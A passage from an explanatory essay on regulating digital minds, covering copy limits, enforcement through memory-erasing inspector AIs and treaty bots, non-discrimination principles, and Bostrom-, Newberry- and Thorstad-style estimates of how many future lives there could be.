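| Exhausted resources | A charge for energy and hardware, or a limit on their use | Eventually, to guarantee each mind a decent share |

A cap is also a poor substitute for some of these rules. Under a cap of a billion digital minds, someone could still swing a close election with 200,001 of them, and all one billion could be unhappy.

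Wages are the most disputed row, because a cap would keep them high. With 4,000 workers instead of 10 million, the wage in the example would be 50 instead of 1. Whether that justifies a cap depends on what people want from high wages. A tax on copies can provide more income than a cap, but the money doesn't fully replace high wages for people who want others to need their work or who fear that a government could stop the payments.

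Limited resources will eventually make some limit on digital minds necessary, but it should apply to the resources they use rather than to their number, because a count ignores how fast each mind runs. Charging for electricity would make a few fast minds pay as much as many slow ones that together use the same amount.

Once all the available computing power was in use, a right to a minimum share of it would effectively limit the population. In the earlier example with 1,000 units of computing, a right to 2 units each would allow at most 500 minds. A society that wanted to keep digital minds above subsistence permanently would therefore need either this kind of limit or minds that chose not to copy themselves, and competition would tend to favour minds that did copy themselves.

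This might not become urgent for a long time. In an interview published by Wilbin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud describes a possible long period in which goods get cheaper and people live in luxury while a machine economy keeps growing. He expects the frightening phase to come later, once the economy has doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce, perhaps land or power. But in the fund example, payments collapse within two years of the first digital claim. Rules about payments and votes would have to be ready before copying began, while a limit on total energy use could come later, unless digital minds were by then powerful enough to block it.

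### Could anyone enforce the rules?

The rules about payments and votes would be the easiest to enforce, because a mind has to come forward to collect a stipend or cast a ballot, and officials can then ask where it came from. They would not need to search for hidden copies, but they would need a reliable register, since a copy might claim to be an unrelated mind.

Copies that somebody wanted to hide would be much harder to find. Hanson expected that covert uploading and copying might continue even under a world government, perhaps with the help of cryptography. On today's chips, a secret workforce of a million minds that each needed 10^15 operations a second would draw a gigawatt, about the output of a large power station, and would be difficult to conceal. On hardware as efficient as a brain, it would need 20 megawatts, which could pass for a factory's consumption. A hundred captive minds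 on such hardware would use 2 kilowatts, no more than an electric kettle. Monitoring electricity use could help enforce a limit on a whole population, but it would not detect someone mistreating captive minds on a single efficient computer.

Digital minds themselves might want a ban on unauthorised copying to be strongly enforced, because it would protect them from kidnapping as well as limit population. Hanson imagined pirates stealing one copy of an upload and torturing millions of illicit copies into working as slaves. He thought uploads might protect themselves by living in physical bodies with skulls that destroyed their contents if anyone broke in, and might hesitate to travel over a network.

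#### Inspectors that forget

Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. They suggest something like the services that protect children from abuse at home. To protect privacy, a digital mind could inspect the computer with full access, report whether it found criminal activity, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it works.

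An inspector like this could search a novelist's computer for imprisoned digital minds without anyone learning the plot of her next book. It would be less intrusive than a human police officer with the same access, and nobody could bribe it later to reveal what it saw. But the novelist would have to trust that the program on her computer was the one whose code she had read, and that it had really forgotten what it saw.

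A government could also abuse an honest inspector by making certain political opinions a crime. The inspector could then report who held them and forget everything else. Even yes-or-no answers reveal a lot if officials can ask a thousand questions. The law would need to fix a short list of crimes in advance and limit how often the inspector could visit.

Inspectors would also have to recognise victims. They could look for stolen copies by comparing files with a register, but identifying an unfamiliar mind in pain would require a test for suffering, which nobody has. Bostrom and Shulman note that some things might become easier to hide in a digital world because more people would use cryptography.

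Searches would be most intrusive for digital people. A powerful AI might create conscious beings inside its own mind and abuse them there, which Bostrom and Shulman call "mind crime". They think protective rules may have to cover the private thoughts of AIs. Searching an upload's computer would mean searching its mind, a power no police force has ever had over humans. Such a search might be justified for a giant AI that could imagine a million people in enough detail to make them conscious. It is much harder to justify for an upload with no more mental capacity than the person it came from, because, like a human, it couldn't do this.

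#### Rival countries

A country with strict limits could fall behind quickly. If it let its digital population double every year while a neighbour let its own double every month, the neighbour's would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Bostrom and Shulman fear that the most ethically concerned countries or companies could be unable to compete if they alone adopted rules, and prefer joint action. Limits on growth therefore need international agreement more than voting rules do, because a country can protect its own elections whatever its neighbours decide.

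Bostrom and Shulman suggest that "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement, could help countries that distrust one another. Two rivals might build one together if both could understand it well enough to find any hidden flaws. If one side had much better engineers, the weaker side could design the bot and let the stronger side inspect it, so that the stronger side would have no chance to hide anything in it. This would work only if the weaker side could build a good enough bot. Bostrom and Shulman are less sure that AI would help countries reach an agreement in the first place.

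#### Minds that already exist

A government that discovers 10,000 illegal copies of a digital mind can't undo the offence without killing them. If it lets them stay with full rights, the creator gets what he wanted, and others will do the same. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that illegally mass-produced copies could be given less political power than similar minds created legally. This would remove one motive for making them without ending any lives, though it would punish the copies for something their creator did. Fining the creator and using the money to support the copies would be fairer, if the government can find the creator and collect the fine.

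### Would limits discriminate against digital minds?

Humans in most countries may have as many children as they like. If uploads think and feel as humans do, a law that limits reproduction only for uploads looks like discrimination. Shulman and Bostrom discuss two relevant principles about beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience. The Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination holds that such beings have the same moral status even if they are made of different materials. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination holds that they have the same moral status even if they came into existence in different ways.

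Neither principle requires identical rules for everyone. In the *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman allow that the ease of copying digital minds may justify different rules on reproduction for them than for otherwise equivalent biological minds. They compare this to campaign finance laws, which may restrict billionaires' freedom of speech because their money lets them exercise it far more than others can.

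Digital minds could multiply far faster than even the most fertile humans. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States whose families averaged nine children for a century. At that rate, with a new generation every 25 years, a population would grow about 400-fold in a hundred years. A digital population that doubled monthly would grow as much in nine months.

A fair law could therefore limit how fast anyone reproduces, whatever they are made of. For example, it could require a bond from anyone who creates more than one new person a year. Nearly all human parents would stay under that limit, while uploads and owners of a garden-debris reactor would have to post the same bond if they exceeded it. A total ban on copying would be much harder to defend. An upload that wants one copy every 25 years would add to the population no faster than many human parents do, so the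 worry about exploding numbers is no reason to refuse it.

Even a rule that applies equally to humans and uploads has hidden effects. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would experience a one-year wait as a thousand years. If the law allowed the human and upload populations to grow only at the same rate, whichever was larger when the law took effect would stay larger.

Some people would defend open favouritism towards humans. States already give more help to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners, and Shulman and Bostrom consider whether humans could claim a similar privilege as members of one community. They note that this argument would not exclude digital minds that had joined the community. A digital assistant who has worked beside someone for ten years may be closer to them than a human stranger on another continent. They also warn that people have used similar arguments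 to justify oppressing many human groups, so anyone who uses such an argument should check what else it would permit.

#### Minds designed to want copies

*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* questions whether human ideas of rights and consent fit minds whose wishes someone has designed. It imagines a political campaign that trains AIs to argue with voters online. After the candidate loses, the AIs keep posting, urging people to fund time travel so the AIs can support him in past elections. Because training has shaped them entirely around persuasion, being unable to post might feel to them the way being unable to breathe feels to a human. Treating this as a free speech dispute would overlook the fact that someone built them to want something nobody else wants them to do.

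The same could be true of reproduction. Many people deeply want children, and childlessness can be a lasting grief. A digital mind might have no wish to copy itself, so even a strict limit would not harm it. But a careless designer might make a mind that found every hour without a new copy agonising. Any limit that protected others would then make that mind suffer, and the mistake would be having built it that way. Regulating which desires creators may give to minds could prevent this conflict, and would restrict liberty less than forbidding existing minds to do what they most want.

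Uploads are different because no engineer chose their wishes. An upload that had always wanted a large family would have as strong a claim to one as the person it was copied from had, at least until its family began to grow faster than any human family could.

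## What do the possible numbers imply for the long-term future?

Limits on digital minds could affect far more lives than there are people today. Bostrom estimated that the future could hold at least 10^58 digital lives, compared with about 10^11 humans so far. On the total view, that many lives can outweigh almost any present concern. It therefore matters how he reached the estimate and whether it should guide decisions.

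### How to estimate all future lives

The basic method is to multiply the number of stars that settlers could reach by the energy each star gives off over its lifetime, then divide by the energy that one life takes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made one estimate for biological humans and another for digital minds (reproduced in the LessWrong forum post *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*). He assumed that no alien civilisation would interfere. Because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, settlers could reach only between 10^18 and 10^20 stars, depending on whether their probes travelled at half the speed of light or close to it.

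For the biological estimate, he supposed that a tenth of stars have a planet that humans could live on, perhaps after some engineering. He also supposed that a billion people would live on each planet for a billion years, and that each person would live for a century.

The digital estimate assumes that Dyson spheres around all the stars power computers running near Landauer's limit. *Superintelligence 8*, another post for the online reading group on the book, puts the total at at least 10^85 operations. Running an emulation for a hundred years at about 10^18 operations a second takes roughly 10^27 operations, so the total is enough for 10^58 such lives.

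| | Biological humans | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable stars | 10^20 | 10^20 |
| Alive at once, per star on average | 10^8 | 10^29 |
| How long they last | 1 billion years | About 30 billion years |
| Total lives of 100 years | 10^35 | 10^58 |

The digital total is 10^23 times the biological one. The largest part of the difference, a factor of about 10^15, comes from how much starlight each population uses. At today's 2.5 kilowatts per person, Bostrom's biological humans would use about one part in 10^15 of it, while his digital minds would use it all. Efficiency accounts for a factor of only a little over a million, since digital minds near Landauer's limit need a little under a millionth of the power per head. The longer duration contributes a factor of about 30, and rounding contributes another factor of 3.

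Bostrom recognised that the biological figure was too low. Humans could live inside giant rotating space stations instead of on planets, which would raise the figure by many orders of magnitude.

*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) makes a fairer comparison. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth, so Newberry multiplies a population of 11 billion by two billion, giving 2 × 10^19 biological humans in the solar system. For digital minds, Newberry assumes 20 watts each and only 1 percent of the Sun's output, which allows about 10^23 minds. If each group could use all the Sun's output, there could be about a million times as many digital minds as humans.

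| Where people live | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar system | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| Reachable universe | 10^45 | 10^54 |

The biological figures in the last two rows look about 100,000 times too low. Newberry multiplies the solar system's 10^19 people by the galaxy's 10^11 stars and gets 10^25 instead of 10^30. With that corrected, digital minds would raise the total for the galaxy or the universe about 10,000-fold, not a billion-fold.

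The future population could be enormous even if digital minds never exist. Settling space makes a bigger difference to Newberry's totals than moving from brains to computers. But digital minds might make the larger totals more likely by making space easier to settle.

### The cost of waiting

Stars have been radiating energy into empty space for billions of years. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that each year's delay in using this energy loses a huge number of potential lives. Someone with the total view might conclude that people should develop technology as fast as possible.

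Bostrom instead concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of a future that could last billions of years, while extinction loses all of it. He therefore prioritized reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. The forum entry *Astronomical waste* suggests using "astronomical waste" only for what is lost through delay, and "astronomical stakes" for what is lost if expansion fails or goes badly wrong.

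If every country banned the creation of digital minds for a century and the future then unfolded as in Bostrom's estimate, the ban would lose about 3 × 10^49 lives, because a century is one part in 300 million of 30 billion years. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would save 10^56 lives, about three million times as many. On the total view, the ban would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good long-term future by more than one in 300 million.

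A permanent limit would prevent far more lives. If the law never allowed more than a trillion digital minds at once, about 3 × 10^20 of them could live over the same period. Practically all of the 10^58 lives would never be lived, even though a trillion minds would seem a huge population to anyone alive now.

The chance that a temporary limit becomes permanent may therefore matter more than its planned length. If that chance is higher than one in 300 million, the expected loss from it is greater than the loss from a century of delay. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them. For example, a government could enforce a ban on copying by giving every new mind a horror of being copied. When the ban was due to end, there might be nobody who wanted to lift it.

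Filling the universe quickly could be just as hard to undo. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sandberg suggested that future minds might discover kinds of value that human brains cannot grasp, much as the earliest living things could not have understood justice. If so, a civilisation that used every star to run the minds it liked best in 2100 might make as large a mistake as one that permanently capped its population.

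Permanently limiting the population around the Sun would reduce the total far less than a century's delay everywhere, because it would affect only one of the 10^20 stars. Bostrom and Shulman observe that on total views, good lives count equally whenever and wherever they take place, so people who hold these views might be content mainly with influence over distant galaxies in the far future. But this arrangement works only if settlers reach the other stars and treat minds well there, and it would do little for uploads near the Sun who want children.

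### Small chances of very large numbers

Someone who doubts most of these assumptions can still get a huge expected number of lives, because expected value multiplies each outcome by its probability. If the chance that digital minds matter morally is one in a thousand, Bostrom's 10^58 lives become an expected 10^55. If the chance that anyone will settle the reachable universe is also only one in a billion, the expected number is still 10^46.

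Newberry describes an extreme sceptic who thinks humanity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the solar system and no chance of going further, and who expects only a trillionth of future resources to support digital minds. Newberry reports that this sceptic should expect 10^28 future lives, although multiplying the listed figures gives only about 10^23. Even the lower number is about a trillion times the number of humans who have ever lived. Nearly all of these lives would be biological, so the large total does not depend on digital minds.

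The same arithmetic can justify a very risky choice. Suppose a civilisation must choose between Bostrom's biological future and his digital one, and thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that digital minds are conscious. The digital future has the higher expected value, at 10^55 lives to 10^35, even though choosing it would probably fill the universe with machines that feel nothing. If we assume a million digital minds per human, which is a fairer comparison, the digital future would still have the higher expected value unless the chance of consciousness was below one in a million.

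Even a tiny chance of a much larger number could outweigh 10^58 lives in expected value. A commenter on *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* cites a physical upper bound of 1.35 × 10^120 operations, enough for 10^93 emulated lives. A one in 10^30 chance of getting close to that bound would be worth an expected 10^63 lives, more than a guaranteed 10^58. Philosophers call the willingness to let tiny probabilities of vast value decide a choice "fanaticism", and many see it as a sign that the reasoning is flawed.

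Sandberg and Manheim argue that known physics puts a finite limit on the value anyone could create, which would prevent infinite values from outweighing all finite ones. They accept, however, that they cannot rule out being wrong about physics. Anyone who gave infinite value even a slight chance and multiplied probability by value would have to ignore every finite number, including 10^58.

One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But this can fail when many people each take a small risk. If a million engineers each ignored a one in a million chance of releasing a miserable mind, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one of them would release such a mind.

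A better reply is that concern for the long-term future need not rely on tiny probabilities. Newberry reports that most estimates of the chance of human extinction within a century are between 1 and 20 percent. One person may have only a tiny effect on that risk, but governments together could have a large one. Rules for digital minds could also affect billions of lives within decades if copying becomes cheap, so the 10^58 figure is not the only reason to take those rules seriously.

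#### The Doomsday Argument

The Doomsday Argument gives a different reason to expect a smaller future. If 10^58 people will eventually exist, a randomly chosen person has only a 10^-47 chance of being among the first 10^11, as we are. On this argument, our early position in history is evidence that the total will be much smaller.

Newberry replies that the Doomsday Argument is highly disputed. A rival principle, the self-indication assumption, implies that a person should also expect to exist in a world with more people, since there are more chances to be one of them. This exactly cancels the effect of the Doomsday Argument. Newberry adds that even if the Doomsday Argument is accepted, the expected number of people is infinite, because the small probabilities of very large populations do not fall fast enough to keep it finite.

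### Will anyone be around to live these lives?

Bostrom's total is the number of lives that could exist, but extinction could prevent most of them. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that leading estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are many orders of magnitude too high.

One of the mistakes Thorstad describes is treating risk as something people can reduce once for the whole future. Bostrom wrote that if the Earth could support 10^16 more lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad points out that the Earth would need a billion years to support that many. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction would have to stay below about two in a million per century. Many researchers who worry about existential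 risk put it at 15 to 20 percent for this century.

Another mistake is to ignore the dangers that remain after people prevent one. If the risk stays at 20 percent a century, humanity will complete only four more centuries on average. At 1 percent, it will complete about a hundred. Using Newberry's biological estimates for the Milky Way, Thorstad finds that the expected number of future lives falls from 10^36 to 10^27 at a 1 percent risk, and to 4 × 10^25 at 20 percent.

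These calculations are generous because they assume the galaxy is full from the beginning. At a constant risk of 1 percent a century, the chance of surviving the 100,000 years it takes light to cross the galaxy is about one in 23,000. The chance of surviving a million years is about 2 × 10^-44. Bostrom's 10^58 lives would take billions of years.

The usual reply is that the risk might be high now but soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If there is a 1 percent chance of this, and the rest of Bostrom's assumptions hold, the expected number of lives is still 10^56. Constant risk is only one possibility, and nearly all the expected lives come from those in which risk falls. Thorstad mostly sets aside the hypothesis that risk will fall in the paper. The fall would have to be very large and lasting, so the hypothesis needs a good argument of its own.

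Spreading out might protect a civilisation. Sandberg said the best protection was probably to have backup civilisations that could resettle the area if one collapsed. But *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* warns that settling space brings new dangers. One hostile group could release self-replicating probes that sought out and destroyed civilisations across the galaxy, possibly including the backups.

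Digital societies might also have more crises per century. Bostrom and Shulman note that if wars and revolutions happened as often per subjective year as they have in human history, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them to live a normal human lifespan. At a thousand times human speed, a century would contain 100,000 subjective years of politics. A small risk per subjective year could become enormous over that time, unless the society became much more stable than any human one.

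#### What this means for a temporary limit

Thorstad's criticism implies that delaying the digital population loses a larger share of its expected lives. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, a delay of one century loses 20 percent of those lives, because there is a one in five chance that the population never starts. If the risk is 1 percent, the loss is 1 percent. Both losses are far larger than the one part in 300 million in the earlier example.

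If the risk stayed constant after a hundred-year ban, even a ban that removed all danger while it lasted would leave the digital population with the same prospects as before, starting a century later. To improve those prospects, the ban would also have to make later centuries safer, perhaps by giving governments time to agree on rules or researchers time to learn how to build minds that do not suffer.

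#### Population forecasts

Thorstad's third criticism is that populations do not automatically grow to fill the available space. He cites a forecast by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more humans will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. Better technology would do little to raise that number if people still wanted small families.

This criticism is much weaker for digital minds. Thorstad leaves them out of this part of his argument and says their population might behave quite differently. If a million digital minds doubled in number every year, there would be more than 30 billion after fifteen years. If the forecast for humans is right, the number of future minds that matter morally will depend almost entirely on whether digital minds do and how freely people copy them.

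### If extra lives don't count, or are bad

On a person-affecting view, the loss of 10^58 possible lives is not a loss for anyone. Thorstad acknowledges that such a view may defeat the argument however large the numbers are.

But a person-affecting view could give more weight to delay than the total view does. Nearly everyone alive today who hoped to survive as an upload would die before a hundred-year ban ended. Someone with this view might support an exception that let each dying person have one running upload, but care little whether the population ever grew beyond that.

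If people who are unsure which view is right multiply the lives at stake under each view by its chance of being correct, the theory with the biggest numbers determines every choice, which is another form of fanaticism. For example, giving the total view even a 1 percent chance of being correct seems to leave 10^56 expected lives at stake. A compromise like the 99.99 to 0.01 split could instead give each view some influence. It could satisfy total views mostly with distant galaxies and still protect the people who care about what happens near home.

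The added lives could also be bad. Bostrom represented the happiness in each of the 10^58 lives as a teardrop of joy, and wrote that the tears could fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. He added that it is really important to make sure they are "tears of joy".

A small share of miserable lives might be enough to make the future bad overall. If every good life had a welfare of 1 and every miserable one had −100, the total would be negative once more than about one life in a hundred was miserable. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would be worried by a far smaller share. Even if only one in a trillion of the 10^58 lives were miserable, there would be 10^46 miserable lives.

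Supporters of a large future can reply that people would have billions of years to improve it, and that minds with any say would not choose misery. That is some reason for hope, but the minds most at risk are those without a say. A society could also build permanent institutions before it learns to recognise suffering.

### Three uses for the same numbers

The numbers are a strong reason not to cap the digital population permanently, but a weak reason to make copies as fast as possible. In Bostrom's estimate, starting a century earlier adds only one part in 300 million to the total. The 10^58 lives that might follow would not justify an AI company's rush to release a billion untested minds next year, because a mistake that spoiled the long-term future would be far worse than the delay.

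People who prioritize preventing suffering can use the same numbers to argue for a strict limit now. Early rules might spread with space settlers, so a failure to protect digital minds in one country could eventually affect a galaxy. MacAskill's *Better Futures* includes AI rights and space governance among the ways to improve the future beyond avoiding near-term catastrophes. If humanity survives but achieves only a tenth of what it could, raising that to a fifth would double the value of the future without making it longer.

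A third group might want to save resources until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. Someone who wanted the largest possible total might therefore store minds as backups and run very few for now. Sandberg has imagined contracts under which a person could sleep for a trillion years and be fairly sure of being woken. Bennett and colleagues, however, doubt that a careful civilisation would need to wait.

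But doing nothing would not save much, because stars shine whether or not anyone collects their light, and the expansion of the universe slowly puts other galaxies out of reach. Newberry notes that less than 0.1 percent of a star's mass ever becomes starlight, and that feeding matter into black holes might be a much better source of energy. So a civilisation that wanted to save resources might send probes out quickly and stop stars from burning, while keeping its population small for a very long time.

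All three groups could accept a temporary limit on copying, as long as the risk of extinction in the meantime was low. They would disagree about when to lift it and whether to delay settling space too.

### Who gets the stars?

Patience is harder when someone else might take the resources first. Bostrom and Shulman argue that a society with access to unclaimed resources in space could quickly become far larger than those without it, which would eventually leave them powerless in any conflict. A country that collected 1 percent of the Sun's output would have about 20 million times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If a country started with as much energy as its rivals and doubled its supply every year while theirs stayed the same, it would have 20 million times as much as they did in a little over 24 years.

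Bostrom and Shulman think a race to grow may be more likely than a costly early attack. Once one side was overwhelmingly stronger, it could get what it wanted by making threats. A country that limited its digital population for good moral reasons could therefore end up with no say in how most digital minds lived. Bostrom and Shulman also fear that countries would build unsafe AI in their hurry to win.

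But a limit on copying need not stop a country from competing for space. It could send out probes run by simple software, claim distant stars and decide later how many minds should live there. Even a group that cared only about happy lives could spend nearly everything on expansion at first and create its population after the competition ended. It would forgo creating a few early lives in exchange for a much larger share of the total resources.

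An agreement on ownership would make the race less urgent. One minimum share that Bostrom and Shulman consider plausible is a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe for each person. With 10^20 reachable stars, each person would get 100,000 of them. Eight billion people would together own less than a hundred-thousandth of the total, leaving plenty for digital minds and people who do not yet exist. Bostrom and Shulman also see a weaker case for existing humanity to control about 10 percent.

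If ownership were secure, a cautious country could wait a century without losing its share to its neighbours. It would not have to persuade them to adopt the same population policy. But ownership would not protect minds that an owner mistreated, so the agreement would still need some rules that applied around every star.

Such rules would be hard to add later. Sandberg pointed out that one side of an intergalactic civilisation might not learn what the other had agreed for a billion years, so settlers may need common standards before they leave. They could take exact copies of a treaty bot, but Bostrom and Shulman note that such copies could preserve tyranny as well as minority rights.

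Strong enforcement would therefore make a bad rule very hard to correct. If the treaty fixed how many digital people could live at each star, a mistake made before the first ship left could last as long as the stars. Owners could still change their minds about that number if the treaty only fixed who owned each star and forbade torture.
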